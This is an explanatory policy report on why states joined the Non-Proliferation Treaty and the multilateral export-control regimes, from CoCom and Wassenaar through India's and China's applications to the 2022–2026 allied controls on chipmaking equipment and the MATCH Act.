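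O'Mahoney chose three countries that ratified soon after India's test, so the evidence from them can show why they joined at that moment, but not how often similar pressure failed elsewhere. Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) combines archival work on the decisions of Australia and Switzerland with a test on membership data. Australia ratified in January 1973, more than a year before India's test, and has large uranium deposits of its own, so the supply threats of 1975 cannot explain its choice.

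Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar's statistical study of ratification, which O'Mahoney discusses, examines a dangerous neighbourhood in combination with a defence pact, and a high level of industry in combination with high energy needs. A threatened state has less use for its own bomb if an ally protects it, and an industrial state that could build one may also need foreign fuel for its power stations. But Japan fitted both descriptions throughout the early 1970s, so these combinations cannot explain why it ratified in 1976 rather than 1971.

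### Why buyers believed the threats

According to Verdier, the United States and the Soviet Union had a de facto monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977. The treaty had left a loophole that let non-members buy material if they accepted inspection of just the plant that would use it. The two superpowers closed this loophole by demanding inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities, which removed the advantage of staying out. The Soviet Union also supported tighter export rules after India's test, so a buyer could not expect to play one superpower against the other.

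The buyers also had no ready substitute for their supplier's fuel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state values keeping the nuclear option at 4 and would lose 20 if its supplier cut off its fuel. It should ratify once it thinks the chance of a cut-off for refusing is above 20 percent. A supplier can therefore secure ratification by hinting at a cut-off, as the United States did with Japan. If another seller could replace most of the fuel, reducing the loss to 5, the chance would have to exceed 80 percent.

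A supplier that controls one essential item can sometimes stop a buyer from purchasing another. When France agreed to sell South Korea a plant that could separate plutonium from used fuel, the United States threatened to stop deliveries to a reactor already under construction and promised to keep its troops in South Korea. Verdier recounts that South Korea dropped the purchase.

Before 1974 there were also few suppliers, and buyers depended on them, yet Ducci had felt safe. India's nuclear test that year made suppliers willing to risk more. Canada put a large reactor sale in doubt, which few exporters would do over a treaty they regarded as a formality. O'Mahoney suggests that the United States held back more because pressing its allies might have harmed its many other dealings with them. It could still cite Congress, which had shown over Egypt and Israel that it was ready to interfere.

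Exceptions quickly weakened the threats. The offers to Egypt and Israel came within weeks of India's test, and the treaty's opponents in Tokyo immediately cited them to argue that Japan would get its fuel even if it didn't join.

### Bargain, pressure or norm?

Gibbons supports part of the "grand bargain" account. She reports that interest in peaceful nuclear energy helped bring several states into the treaty in its early years. She also cites a 1962 United Nations inquiry, which suggested that states without nuclear weapons would accept such a treaty mainly because it would bind others too. The account best fits states that had no weapons plans and wanted research reactors.

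For Italy and South Korea, the bargain had become hard to distinguish from coercion. The treaty describes peaceful nuclear energy as a right, but in 1975 their suppliers treated it as something they could withhold. Whether a state sees conditional supply as a reward for joining or a penalty for staying out depends on what it expected to receive anyway. Italy had expected to receive its uranium, so it saw the condition as a threat. The promise of disarmament seems to have played little part in any of the three decisions.

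A third explanation is that governments join because other states and their own citizens come to see staying out as wrong. Gibbons thinks the norm against proliferation is perhaps the treaty's greatest success and has grown stronger with time. If so, the norm should explain later decisions to join better than early ones. Public feeling alone did not bring Japan into the treaty. Sato told Nixon in 1972 that all Japanese abhorred nuclear weapons, but his government still did not ratify it.

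The best measurement of normative pressure comes from a different treaty, the 2017 agreement that bans nuclear weapons outright. *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* divides 197 states into 14 regional groups and measures the pressure on each state by the share of its regional partners that had signed or acceded before the treaty took effect in January 2021.

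States under more regional pressure were significantly more likely to commit. But the pressure worked only on states that had already made non-proliferation commitments and did not see the ban as a threat to their security. The study counts 44 states as having this security concern because they have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's. Neighbours often share a security situation, which may explain some of the apparent effect of pressure. Verdier's data on the NPT also showed a modest effect from neighbours.

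A country can also join for several of these motives at once. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a hypothetical country that had planned to build nuclear weapons but joined reluctantly because of allied pressure, the offer of technology and the fear of becoming a pariah. Of the three cases, Italy comes closest to this description, although its ministers talked about fuel far more than reputation.

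### The latecomers of the 1990s

France and China joined in 1992 and kept their weapons, since the treaty already recognised them as nuclear powers. Neither needed to be threatened with the loss of foreign nuclear fuel. Membership mainly restricted what they could do for other states, by forbidding them to help non-nuclear states build nuclear weapons and requiring inspections on their nuclear exports.

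South Africa gave up much more, dismantling half a dozen nuclear weapons and joining in 1991 as a non-nuclear state. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had detected preparations for a South African nuclear test and alerted the United States, which pressed the government to stop. South Africa still stayed outside the treaty for more than a decade. It decided to join as the Cold War was ending and white minority rule was collapsing, which removed much of the government's reason for having a bomb. Its accession helped persuade other African holdouts to join. They may have been responding to a norm, but South Africa's neighbours also no longer lived beside an undeclared nuclear power.

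Argentina and Brazil had each kept open the option of building nuclear weapons, partly because of the other. Both returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, set up mutual inspections in 1991 and accepted IAEA inspection of all their facilities in 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. By then they had agreed with each other to most of what the treaty required, so joining added few obligations.

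The United States also lobbied intensely in this period. Gibbons considers American leadership vital both to persuading states to join and to the 1995 decision to make the treaty permanent. The former American diplomat Linda Gallini recalled that officials identified every decision-maker in the world with a say in that vote and made thousands of approaches. The State Department gave delegates from small Pacific islands air tickets to New York, hotel bookings and instructions on how to vote. Such favours can win over a state with no strong interest in the outcome, but they could not have persuaded South Africa to give up its nuclear weapons.

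### The three that never joined

India has objected to the treaty's two classes of member from the start. Its officials have called the regime a form of "apartheid" since the late 1960s, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Think Again* (1998). The treaty is unequal, but more than 180 other states accepted the same inequality. India also had a nuclear-armed rival in China. Because India first tested a device after the treaty's 1967 cut-off for recognised nuclear powers, it could now join only by disarming. Gibbons suggests a separate political agreement in which India would promise the five recognised powers to follow the treaty's rules, since formally adding a sixth would be very difficult.

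Canada suspended its nuclear supplies to India after the 1974 test, but India still refused to join. The threat of losing supplies had moved Italy to join, but India already had a device and placed a much higher value on keeping it. Pakistan long refused to join unless India did. After both countries tested in 1998, the United States imposed economic sanctions but waived nearly all of them by the end of the year, so the penalty for staying out was lighter than it had first appeared.

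Israel wanted the reactors that the United States offered it in 1974, but it backed away when the United States made the sale conditional on inspection of all Israeli nuclear facilities. O'Mahoney suggests that Israel may have been protecting its reactor at Dimona, which it used for its weapons programme.

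## How did the supplier regimes gain members, and whom did they keep out?

Any state can join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by accepting its terms, but joining a supplier regime requires every member's consent. The first of these regimes, CoCom, coordinated the Western embargo on the communist bloc from 1950 to 1994 and never had more than 17 members. The regimes that outlasted it grew much larger and admitted several states that their controls had once targeted.

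### How CoCom gained its members

Britain and France began negotiating a common embargo list with other European governments in 1949, after learning of Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb. Casey cites a telegram in which American officials said they wanted the British to take the lead, because they thought other governments would then be more likely to cooperate. By January 1950 the United States and eight European states had agreed on their lists and set up the committee. It met in secret, and its decisions had to be unanimous (Bown 2023).

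The United States also used its aid as leverage. Some of the American negotiators worked for the agency that distributed Marshall Plan aid. In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which denied military, economic and financial assistance to any country that did not embargo strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Christopher Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state, says the threat of American sanctions was an important reason why members accepted and followed CoCom's rules (Ford (2022), in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*). The American government, however, told Congress in 1953 that the controls rested on voluntary agreement. It had reason to say so, because European governments did not want to look coerced.

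The Battle Act came after CoCom's founding, so it can't be why the first members joined, although the United States was already providing Marshall aid by then. The United States also didn't always carry out its threat to cut off aid. President Harry Truman continued Denmark's aid after it delivered a tanker to the Soviet Union in 1952.

Fear of the Soviet Union explains more of the changes in what members were willing to embargo. The Europeans accepted a broad embargo because of the Korean War, which began in 1950. By the mid-1950s, after the war had ended, they were pressing CoCom to remove goods from the list. American economic aid to Western Europe was also shrinking then, so we can't use the timing to fully separate the effects of fear and aid.

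The United States often wanted to slow the whole Soviet economy, while its allies wanted to withhold only goods with clear military uses. They differed because the United States depended far less on trade with Eastern Europe than its European allies did. It cut its exports there from $350 million in 1947 to less than $10 million in 1952.

At CoCom's regular meetings, each government learned what the others were refusing to sell, and so had less reason to worry that a neighbour would take its customers. Neither aid nor fear could solve that problem. In the earlier example of two suppliers, B refused to sell only if it believed that A would refuse too, and the meetings gave CoCom's members reason to believe this of each other. Secrecy also helped, because it let a government deny its part in the embargo to its own voters and to Moscow. The United States did not reveal CoCom's existence until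 1953, and the committee never published its lists.

A member that wanted to sell a highly controlled item to the Soviet bloc needed the consent of all the others. The United States requested the most of these exceptions and also vetoed the most, which its partners resented.

### Easier licences for neutral states

The embargo that NATO members and Japan coordinated through CoCom would have achieved little if Soviet buyers could order the same machines through neutral countries such as Austria or Sweden. Neutral states did not want to join a committee directed against one side in the Cold War, so the United States offered them an alternative to membership. From 1985, American law allowed the government to treat a non-member's licence applications like a member's if that country adopted comparable controls.

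This was a side payment like the one A offered B. Sweden and Switzerland wanted American computers and components more than Soviet orders for restricted goods, and they could adopt the controls as national policy without giving up their neutrality. Ford lists eleven governments that followed CoCom's controls to some degree without joining, including Austria, Finland, India and Singapore. Even China, a target of the embargo, cooperated with some of the restrictions when its leaders feared the Soviet Union. CoCom relaxed its rules on exports to China several times in the 1980s.

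### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines. A shipyard in Leningrad could use them to cut smoother, quieter submarine propellers, which are harder for sonar to detect. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The companies described the equipment in their export papers as simpler models that CoCom allowed.

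An employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom about it in 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. Japan prosecuted only in 1987, after the United States had pressed the case and Norway had opened its own investigation. Congress then barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years. Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff.

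CoCom had no inspectors, so it depended on each government to check its own exporters, and the Japanese government had little reason to doubt a respected company. The case also showed that the United States could punish a foreign company when CoCom could not. The damage to Western security is harder to establish, because the Soviet navy had begun making its submarines quieter before the machines arrived. An American spy ring had helped by telling Moscow how easily the US Navy could track them.

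Ford calls CoCom arguably the most successful export control regime in history, because it slowed the growth of Soviet military power. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, stress that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. They also argue that such regimes grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. Both judgements can be right if CoCom mostly delayed Soviet purchases and made them more expensive, but nobody can observe what the Soviet Union would have bought without it.

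### What the Wassenaar Arrangement gave up

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many American allies saw CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. The United States was ambivalent. The members closed the committee on 31 March 1994, as one would expect when a group loses the outside enemy that held it together.

Most of COCOM's former members still wanted to coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. In 1996 they founded the Wassenaar Arrangement with Russia and several other former communist states. *The Reincarnation of COCOM* (Lipson 1999) weighs three explanations for why states formed a new regime without a common enemy. Realists look to power and threats, neoliberals to the practical benefits of institutions, and constructivists to shared norms. The practical benefits are clear, since governments had spent decades drawing up detailed control lists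 and exporters wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules.

Wassenaar kept CoCom's lists but dropped the features that had made CoCom strong. It has no named target. Members can no longer veto one another's exports, and they may sell a controlled item as long as they notify the others. They may also license a sale that another member has refused, which CoCom had forbidden. A State Department official told the Senate in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM," and in 2001 the Senate Banking Committee called Wassenaar the least effective of the multilateral regimes.

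The founders gave up these features to include Russia, which would not have joined a committee directed against it. According to Ford, Russia overcame American reluctance to admit it by agreeing not to sell Iran equipment for separating plutonium. Wassenaar did have an unofficial purpose at first. An American under secretary of state said that every participant had to have a national policy of withholding arms and sensitive technology from Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

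China was not on that list, and the members disagreed about how to treat it. Pryor (2016), in *Beyond Economics and Security*, a study of American, British and Japanese licensing, cites a 2004 report that European and Japanese governments had approved sales of chipmaking equipment to China at least two generations ahead of Wassenaar's threshold. When the United States blocked or delayed a sale, European and Japanese suppliers quickly took over the sale. Under CoCom, Washington could have vetoed those exports. Pryor suggests that such differences depend partly on threat and profit, but also on whether a country's defence ministry has a say in its licensing.

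Wassenaar kept the rule that every member must agree to a change in the lists, so a single member that objects on principle can block every change. Agreement is also harder to reach in a larger group. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, a group of 17 will agree 84 percent of the time and a group of 42 only 66 percent.

### Giving up missiles to get in

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime began while CoCom still existed. Each restricted a kind of weapon instead of targeting a bloc, so members had less reason to exclude communist states. The Soviet Union belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group from its early years. The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq had bought some ingredients for its chemical weapons through ordinary trade.

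Seven Western industrial countries founded the missile regime in 1987. Its members agree to refuse almost all exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more, and to restrict exports of their parts. By 1997 it had 29 members. According to a study from that year, which Casey cites, Argentina, Brazil, Russia and South Africa had all been among the regime's targets.

| State | Missile regime | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Wassenaar Arrangement | Australia Group |
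|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Member | Member | Member | Member |
| Brazil | Member | Member | Outside | Outside |
| South Africa | Member | Member | Member | Outside |
| Russia | Member | Member | Member | Outside |
| India | Member | Outside | Member | Member |
| China | Outside | Member | Outside | Outside |

Argentina had been developing a medium-range missile, the Condor II, with Egyptian and Iraqi partners. President Carlos Menem's government cancelled the missile under American pressure and joined the regime in 1993. South Africa abandoned a rocket programme that could have produced long-range missiles and joined in 1995. Brazil joined the same year, after adopting new export controls and renouncing long-range military missiles, but it kept its civilian space rocket.

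The delay in these cases came mainly from the applicants, which had programmes they would have had to give up to join. The members decided how much each applicant had to give up, and Brazil got better terms than South Africa. Membership brought easier access to space technology, and American law largely exempted exports licensed by a member government from missile sanctions. But these benefits were probably not decisive on their own. The political changes that led all three countries into the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1990s were already under way, and all three were short of money for missiles.

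Russia received a more explicit inducement to join the missile regime. It had agreed to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them, and in 1992 the United States sanctioned the Russian and Indian space agencies. In 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the production technology. The United States opened the commercial satellite launch market to Russian rockets and brought Russia into its space station project, and Russia joined the regime in 1995.

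### India's four applications

For decades India did not want to join the regimes, because it saw them as a way for rich countries to withhold advanced technology. India's nuclear test in 1974 had led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India's position changed after 2005, when the United States offered it civilian nuclear cooperation in return for commitments that included following the nuclear and missile guidelines.

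In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. This let India buy foreign reactors and uranium without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the group itself. India got most of the commercial benefit of membership, but no say in the group's future rules.

India applied to the missile regime in 2015. Italy objected while India was holding an Italian marine whom it accused of killing Indian fishermen. Italy dropped its objection after he went home in May 2016, and India joined in June. The consensus rule had let Italy use the application as leverage in a dispute unrelated to missiles. India entered the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. China belongs to neither, so it had no vote on India's admission.

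India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016. China, which has a vote in the group, argued that members should first agree on criteria for admitting any state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several other governments also had doubts about making an exception for one country. Pakistan applied the same month, and if India became a member first, it could veto Pakistan's admission.

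China's objection to India's membership has a basis in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own practice, which treats membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an important consideration. The objection also helps China's ally Pakistan and hinders India, a rival, so India suspects that the principle is an excuse. Ford thinks India should be a member because it has a large nuclear industry and may become an exporter. The group's members have clearly caused the delay since 2016, but for most of the forty years before that, India did not want to join.

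### Why China got into one regime

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It already belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to the Zangger Committee, a smaller group that lists the nuclear exports requiring inspection under the treaty. As a nuclear power, it also had an interest in stopping others from getting the bomb. In May 2004, shortly before joining, China signed a contract to build a second nuclear reactor in Pakistan. It later argued that its earlier agreements with Pakistan covered further reactors, which the group's rules would normally have forbidden.

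In 2003 China told the missile regime that it wished to join. West (2007), in *Putting Reins on the Dragon*, describes benefits China stood to gain, including better rocket technology, more customers for its satellite launches and a stronger case for joining work on the International Space Station. China had published a list of controlled missile technology in 2002 and held three rounds of talks with the regime in 2004, but the members turned it down that October.

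The missile regime's members doubted China's promises because it had repeatedly pledged to follow the regime's guidelines and then broken its word. According to Ford, such pledges had won it relief from American sanctions at least twice. In late 2003, American officials were still accusing Chinese companies of helping Pakistan build missiles. A member that cheated could also have used the regime's confidential exchanges to learn what other governments knew about its own suppliers.

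SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says that China's applications to the missile regime, the Australia Group and Wassenaar all stalled because of members' concerns, and that China then lost interest. An applicant that expects to be refused has less reason to make expensive changes to its exports.

### Capacity or interest?

Membership in a regime depends on both what the applicant wants and what the members will allow, and the two are hard to separate. Security Council Resolution 1540 avoids this problem because it binds every state, whether or not a regime has admitted it. In *Complying by Denying* (2011), the political scientists Douglas Stinnett, Bryan Early, Cale Horne and Johannes Karreth used the resolution to study why some states had built better control systems than others.

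A state with weak controls may see no benefit in them, or it may lack the trained officials, laws and money to run them. Stinnett and his colleagues tested both explanations and found that capacity mattered more. If so, training and equipment should do more than threats to improve controls in many countries. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because rich states with capable officials also tend to make the listed goods and depend on trade with the United States, which gives them more interest in controls.

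China seems to have adopted export controls because its interests changed, more than its capacity. In the 1980s its government could direct its state-owned exporters, but it chose to let them sell weapons and sensitive equipment to states such as Iran, Libya and Pakistan. Its officials put economic growth first and saw non-proliferation as a burden for rich countries. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and over the next decade passed laws on nuclear, chemical, biological and missile exports.

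West tested nine possible reasons for the change and found support for five. China wanted Western technology and trade, calmer relations with the United States and Japan, and leverage over American arms sales to Taiwan. It also feared that terrorists in its western provinces might get dangerous weapons. The fifth reason was its general move away from socialism. West rejected the claims that China was joining the West against a common threat, trying to deny Taiwan weapons, or trying to weaken undemocratic governments. He could not confirm that contact with democracies had made Chinese officials think more like them.

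The evidence for the five explanations is uneven. Fear of terrorism after September 2001 may explain tighter border checks, but not a policy that began in 1992. China moved away from socialism at the same time as it introduced new controls, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. The evidence that trade played a role is stronger. West says that the United States and other countries told China it needed better export controls before it could join the World Trade Organization, which it did in 2001. The organisation's rules contain no such condition, so the demand, if governments made it, was political.

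Pakistan was the main exception. In 1994 and 1995, after China had joined the treaty, a Chinese company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges that enrich uranium. China had supported Pakistan against India since the 1960s, and limiting these exports would have weakened an ally against a rival. China's controls improved most where they helped its trade and least where they affected its position in South Asia. Some of the remaining gaps were due to limited capacity, since West found that China had only a limited system for checking where its exports ended up.

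### Working around Russia

Russia belongs to three of the supplier regimes, and most of their members have been trying to cut off its military supplies since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. SIPRI reports that Russia has blocked new entries in all three. Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022, although its negotiations were often slow before then. The Australia Group does not have this problem because Russia is not a member.

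Governments have responded by adopting the blocked control-list entries without Russia. SIPRI says Wassenaar remained useful for discussing controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing, which members and the EU then added to their own lists. The United States encouraged this by offering easier licensing to countries with matching rules.

States also formed a separate coalition against Russia. In 2022 the United States applied its foreign direct product rule to goods going to Russia or Belarus, but it exempted countries that adopted substantially similar controls. Casey reports that 37 did so. Companies in those countries could then deal with their own licensing office instead of the American one. Many of these states wanted to punish the invasion anyway, so the exemption explains the form of their controls better than their willingness to adopt them. Wolf and Weinstein saw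 this response as an opportunity because, for the first time since the Cold War, allies had changed their controls together for strategic purposes beyond the four regimes.

Governments' export controls match less closely when each government keeps its own list than when they share one. In a 2022 study cited by Casey, Ricardo Hausmann and two colleagues examined the product categories that the United States or the EU had restricted for Russia. Both had restricted about half of these categories, the EU alone 31 percent, and the United States alone 19 percent. The governments spent much of the following year bringing their rules closer together.

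### Replace the regimes or repair them?

Ford argues that governments should keep the nuclear, chemical and biological regimes but stop relying on Wassenaar and the missile regime to deal with great powers. Rival nuclear powers still share an interest in stopping others from getting nuclear weapons, as they did during the Cold War. Wassenaar and the expanded missile regime rest on the 1990s assumption that large states would cooperate against a few small, dangerous ones. This no longer holds, and Russia can veto any change.

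He adds that the regimes find it hard to remove old restrictions. The United States wanted to loosen the missile regime's rules on drones, which treated a large drone much like a ballistic missile. It could not get agreement, so it changed how it interpreted the rules.

China's policy of combining its civilian and military industries also means that a licensing officer who approves a sale to a civilian company cannot be confident that the army will not use the product. Ford concludes that controls should depend more on the destination country than on the item or the named buyer. He wants small groups of like-minded suppliers to set these controls, giving friendly countries easier terms and occasionally penalising those who help an adversary. There was a precedent even within CoCom, where from 1984 the United States went beyond the committee's list by coordinating limits on supercomputers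 with Japan, and later with Canada.

SIPRI objects that controls aimed at particular countries damage the regimes' legitimacy. Many non-members copy the regimes' lists because the lists apply to all destinations and serve a purpose that most states accept. If governments come to see export controls as a weapon in trade disputes, they may stop copying the lists or start using their own controls the same way. SIPRI notes that the United States has bargained with its controls in trade talks and that China has used its own against Japan after a dispute over Taiwan.

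There is also a practical argument for keeping Russia in. The regimes have no procedure for expelling a member, and because they decide by consensus, Russia would have to agree to any decision to remove it. The other members could leave and found new regimes, but they would have to renegotiate everything and would lose Russia's formal commitment to the existing lists.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier outside a regime makes sales that do 6 units of harm a year to the members' security, and that membership would stop half of those sales. Its membership would then prevent 3 units of harm a year. If each control-list entry it blocks does the other members 1 unit of harm, its membership does more harm than good once it blocks more than three entries a year. If the others can recover two-thirds of the value of blocked entries by adopting them nationally, that threshold rises to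 nine. The workarounds that Russia's vetoes have produced therefore make removing Russia less urgent.

This argument depends on how far Russia still follows the regimes' rules. It is strongest for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because Russia is a major nuclear exporter with its own reasons for restraint. It is weaker for Wassenaar, because Russia is at war and has been buying arms from North Korea, one of the states that Wassenaar's founders meant to isolate.

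Some of the nuclear group's troubles also have little to do with Ukraine. Its members have never agreed to require buyers to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access. The United States and Japan require it, but China, Russia and South Korea do not. Ford complains that the difference gives the less careful suppliers a commercial advantage.

A 2026 SIPRI assessment finds that proposals for alternative arrangements have gained little support, which SIPRI interprets as a sign of the regimes' continuing value. The lack of support could equally mean that governments fear Chinese retaliation if they join a group directed against China. American commitment has also weakened. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. China praised the regimes in a policy paper at the end of that year, although its own controls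 now go far beyond their lists.

SIPRI suggests that members reconsider China's old applications, in the hope that membership would bring its controls closer to the common standard. China is a much more important supplier than it was in 2004, so its cooperation would matter more. But joining would give it a veto over new listings in the missile regime, Wassenaar and the Australia Group. Russia alone has blocked several major listings at Wassenaar.

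## Why did Japan, the Netherlands and other chip-industry states adopt controls, and why only in part?

The United States imposed its chip controls on 7 October 2022 without its allies' prior agreement, rather than taking them to the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia could have blocked them. It then asked Japan and the Netherlands to take similar steps. Both introduced controls on chipmaking tools the following summer, but their companies could still sell and service much that American companies could not.

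### From October 2022 to the allied rules

The October 2022 rules required a licence for American help to any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant a manufacturing process of 16 nanometres or below, a label for the technology's generation. American toolmakers lost business as a result, but their Chinese customers could still buy from Tokyo Electron in Japan or ASML in the Netherlands, whose lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon.

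In January 2023 the United States reached a deal with Japan and the Netherlands. The three governments did not publish its terms. Robert Rogowsky, a trade economist who has studied export controls among the G7 countries, describes the deal as a "mutual understanding" without a formal commitment.

Japan's trade ministry issued its rules on 23 May 2023 and they took effect on 23 July, as the documents translated in CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* show. They require a licence for 23 kinds of equipment. Eleven of these deposit thin films on a silicon wafer, four are for lithography, and the rest clean, etch, heat or inspect the wafer, according to IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024). The rules cover exports to every country, but Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules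 Take Effect* notes a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories. China is not one of them, so Japan can treat it more strictly without naming it.

Since 2019 the Netherlands has kept ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for the best machines of the previous generation, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and print through a film of water, a technique called immersion. A month later the United States claimed control over shipments of two older immersion models to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government extended its own rules to both models in September 2024 and took over the licensing. In April 2025 it added controls on some measuring and inspection equipment.

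Chinese factories stocked up on chipmaking tools in the months between the announcement and enforcement of the controls. China imported $5 billion of these tools in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data cited by CSIS. Most of the tools came from the Netherlands and Japan.

### What the rules left out

Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official, told the US Senate in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese controls would leave three gaps. Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help advanced Chinese factories. Neither government would restrict named Chinese firms, as the American Entity List does. Neither would specifically control what its companies supplied to China's own toolmakers, which need foreign components.

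Servicing may be the most important omission. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts, including on models they can no longer sell there. American toolmakers have had to stop. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, some experts think the machines would be unusable within a year without this help. ChinaTalk is less sure, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could keep working for the factories, and Chinese companies can make some of the parts. Lithography machines would be the hardest to replace.

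Many older machines also stayed on sale. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses DUV machines to make AI processors for Huawei. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that industry insiders estimate only about 40 percent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 percent. It also cites an estimate that China's factories now own 340 or more DUV machines, up from fewer than half as many at the end of 2023. If that is right, more than half of them arrived after the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect.

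Even for listed machines, governments differ in how they decide licence applications. American officials generally presume they will refuse to license controlled chips for China. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply such a presumption to its tools, and the Dutch government judges each application separately.

### How far the law explains the gaps

CSIS compared the legal powers of the United States with those of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The allies' laws grew out of the supplier regimes, which were meant mainly to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

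| Kind of control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed items | Can single out China and reach foreign-made goods | Can add items beyond the regimes' lists, but have no real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule |
| Named buyers | Entity List includes Chinese chip and AI firms | EU has no such list and must use sanctions; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
| Forbidden uses | Includes making advanced chips in China | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses, with a possible exception for the EU |
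| Services | Americans need a licence to support advanced Chinese factories | Weapons of mass destruction only, though South Korea and Taiwan can use other laws |

The United States and its allies differ over services partly because they interpret the risk differently. The United States also based its rule on weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that help with advanced chips could support their development, but its allies have not accepted that interpretation.

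Without extraterritorial powers, a state's control list can be easy to avoid. Japan had no rule covering Japanese technology used abroad, so when it tightened licensing for exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies avoided the licensing by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries.

But the law did not stop governments that wanted to impose controls. The Netherlands used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted items on public security grounds. Japan used a law from 1949. A government can also ask its legislature for new powers, as China has done with at least five laws since 2020. The legal limits explain why the allied controls took the form of lists, but not why the lists left out so many machines or why officials kept approving sales.

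### South Korea, Taiwan and Germany

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's main makers of memory chips, run factories in China. The South Korean government has repeatedly used an industrial-secrets law to stop companies from moving technology to China, but it did so to protect Korean competitiveness. It has been wary of American controls partly because they change without warning. Rogowsky notes that the United States granted South Korea some exceptions and then reversed them.

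Taiwan faces the most direct threat from China and comes closest to the American approach. CSIS treats it as a partial exception to the finding that no ally has China-wide controls on advanced chipmaking. Taiwan also uses rules outside its export-control system to restrict what its citizens and firms may do for the Chinese chip industry. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers.

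The original American rules barely affected German companies, which mostly make mid-range chips and chemicals. In its 2023 strategy on China, Germany called the country a systemic rival and stressed protecting critical technologies. According to Rogowsky, however, Berlin wants countries such as India to join the controls, so that they do not look like rules a Western bloc is imposing on everyone else. Germany also trades heavily with China, and a broad coalition takes longer to assemble, so Berlin can prefer one both on principle and because it delays controls.

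### A reward and a threat

In September 2024 the United States offered allies a reward for matching its controls. It restricted exports of quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking tools and metal 3D printers, and created a licence exception for countries with equivalent rules. American companies can send the restricted items to those countries without applying for a licence. This resembles the easier licensing that the United States once offered neutral states that followed CoCom's rules.

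The exception is probably worth less than that offer was, because an ally that expects Washington to approve its licences anyway saves only paperwork and time. Those savings are small compared with the sales a toolmaker would lose in China.

On 2 December 2024, the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory. It exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which it expected to control their own exports. South Korea got no exemption, although CSIS notes that it might receive one later by adopting equivalent controls. States therefore had a reason to adopt their own controls, since doing so could keep their companies' sales under their own licensing offices rather than the US one.

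### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties tried to put a deadline on that threat by introducing the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would bar sales of all immersion DUV machines to China. It would also restrict other equipment, spare parts and servicing at every facility belonging to five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei. An early amendment dropped a similar nationwide ban on one type of etching tool.

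The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and the Senate version allows one extension of up to 90 days. If they missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American restrictions to their companies. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article opposing the bill, points out that the House version bars officials from using its waiver to accept allied rules that are weaker in practice.

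In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports one concession to toolmakers, who would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. Congress had not yet passed the defence act at that point.

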